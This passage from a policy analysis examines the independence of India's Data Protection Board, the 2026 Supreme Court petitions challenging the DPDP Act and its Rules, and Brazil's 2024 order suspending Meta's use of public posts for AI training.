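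A defender could add that the government appoints the heads of most Indian regulators, including the Reserve Bank, and that officials on loan know how departments keep their records. This argument is reasonable for complaints against companies, where the government usually has no stake, but much weaker for complaints against UIDAI, the police or a welfare department. The permission rule for later jobs discourages members from moving to a company they regulated, but it also gives the government another favour to grant or refuse.

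### The challenge to the privacy law

On 2 February 2026 Venkatesh Nayak, a campaigner for the right to information, asked the Supreme Court to strike down parts of the DPDP Act and its Rules. *Supreme Court Observer's Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026) sets out the provisions under attack:

| Provision | What it does | Nayak's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Section 44(3) | Removes the public-interest test for personal information | It bars disclosure without any weighing |
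| Section 17(1)(c) and 17(2) | Exempt crime investigations and state agencies | They allow surveillance without safeguards |
| Section 33(1) | Limits penalties to "significant" breaches | Nobody has defined the word |
| Section 36 | Lets the government demand information from the Board and from organisations that hold data | It sets no real limits on what the government may ask for |
| Rule 17 | Creates the selection committees | The government dominates a body that will judge it |
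| Rule 23(2) | Lets the government forbid an organisation to tell people that it handed over their data | It gives them no chance to object |

The journalist Nitin Sethi, The Reporters' Collective and the National Campaign for People's Right to Information also filed petitions. Another group, led by Geeta Sheshu, objects that the Act gives no compensation to people whose data leaks, according to Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI*.

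#### The hearings so far

On 16 February Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justices Joymalya Bagchi and Vipul Pancholi asked the government to respond but refused to suspend the provisions. Rediff's *SC to hear pleas against Digital Personal Data Protection Act* (2026) reported that the court would not "thwart a regime introduced by Parliament" before hearing the case. According to The Tribune, the Chief Justice called the issue "complex but interesting" and thought some problems might need fixing.

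Courts are usually right to hesitate before suspending a new law, but this amendment had taken away an existing right three months earlier, and officials could use it to refuse requests until the case ended. The judges could have left the amendment in force and ordered officials to record, with each refusal, whether they had considered the public interest under Section 8(2). That would have put little burden on the government and given the court evidence of how officials use the new clause.

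On 12 March the court asked for a response to a further petition and said it would examine what counts as public and as private data (Bawa, 2026, *'Interesting Question Is What's Public Data & Personal Data?'*). The fullest argument came on 7 August, when Justice Bagchi asked whether Parliament could impose a blanket ban on disclosing personal information or had to take a proportionate approach. His question is central to the proportionality test, because the old clause is an obvious example of a less restrictive rule. Bagchi was less receptive to the press, pointing out that neither the Right to Information Act nor the leading judgment on it gives journalists a special exemption beyond the constitutional right to free speech. The government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, promised a written reply within two weeks.

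The challenge then gained some powerful supporters. On 27 October the court took up a petition from an association of 21 publishers, including Network18 and NDTV (The News Minute, *SC seeks Union govt response to media body's petition*, 2026). Companies linked to Mukesh Ambani and Gautam Adani, two of India's richest businessmen, are among the publishers' owners. The publishers' lawyer argued that the lack of an exemption for journalism amounts to censorship before publication (Roy and Chatterjee, *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*, 2026). The publishers also asked for a stay, and the judges asked the government to respond to both the petition and the stay request (Hindustan Times, *Data protection law challenge*, 2026).

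Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026) reported that the case would next be heard on 17 November, together with the older petitions. It isn't clear whether that hearing took place. The provisions are almost certainly still in force, because a stay would have been major news and no outlet appears to have reported one.

#### Which judges have the case

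Accounts differ on which bench will decide the case. In February the three judges referred the petitions to a larger bench, which in India normally means at least five judges when a case raises a substantial constitutional question. But three judges again heard the arguments in August, with Justice V. Mohana in place of Pancholi, and the publishers' petition went before the same three judges. Either the Chief Justice has not yet formed the larger bench, or the judges have decided to hear some of the arguments first.

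The composition of the bench matters because it could delay the ruling. The privacy question in the Aadhaar case waited two years for a larger bench while enrolment continued. If the government appoints the Board's members before the court rules on Rule 17, the judges may again face a system that is already running, and would have to decide what happens to the members and their orders.

### Brazil's order to Meta

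Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, showed in 2024 how quickly a regulator can act on AI training. Meta's new privacy policy in Brazil, which took effect on 26 June, allowed it to train generative AI on people's public posts, photographs and captions from Facebook and Instagram. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend this use of the data or be fined 50,000 reais (about 9,000 dollars) a day. It thought Meta had probably relied on the wrong legal basis, told users too little, made it too hard to object, and failed to protect children's data.

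Meta disputed the order and switched off some of its generative AI features in Brazil. On 30 August the ANPD let it resume under a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps, provide a simpler form for refusing, and wait 30 days after the notices before using the data. It could not use data from the accounts of people under 18 until the ANPD made a final decision on them.

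The order came within a week of the new policy, before Meta could have done much training. The final terms were milder than many privacy campaigners wanted, because people who ignored the notice were still included by default. But the order made Meta give users a usable way to opt out before it took their data, when opting out could still keep the data out of the model.

Unlike the ANPD, India's Board would have to wait for a complaint before acting. The closest Indian equivalent to the ANPD's action so far is the Delhi High Court's order restricting Bajaj Finance's facial recognition cameras, which depended on one man being willing to sue.

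Brazil's data protection authority started inside the president's office, and legislators made it autonomous in 2022. Its directors need the Senate's approval and serve fixed four-year terms. It has sanctioned public bodies, including the national social security institute, although Brazilian law does not let it fine them. Meta was easier to confront in one respect, because a regulator that acts against a foreign company rarely angers the ministers who fund it.

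### Repairs that do not need a new Act

India's government could improve the Board considerably by amending the Rules, which it can do without a vote in Parliament. It could have a Supreme Court judge chair both selection committees and add the leader of the opposition, who already helps to choose information commissioners. It could let the Board recruit permanent staff and exempt members from the civil service's disciplinary code. The two-year term and the ban on starting inquiries are in the Act, so only Parliament can change those.

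Some of the gap could close without any amendment. From May 2027 the Board must also consider references from state governments and directions from courts. A state that suspected a central agency of mishandling its residents' records could refer the case, even if none of the residents knew about it. A High Court hearing a petition like Bhole's could direct the Board to inspect a company's logs, which judges lack the time and technical staff to do themselves. Both routes require the government to appoint members to the Board, which it could do under existing law.
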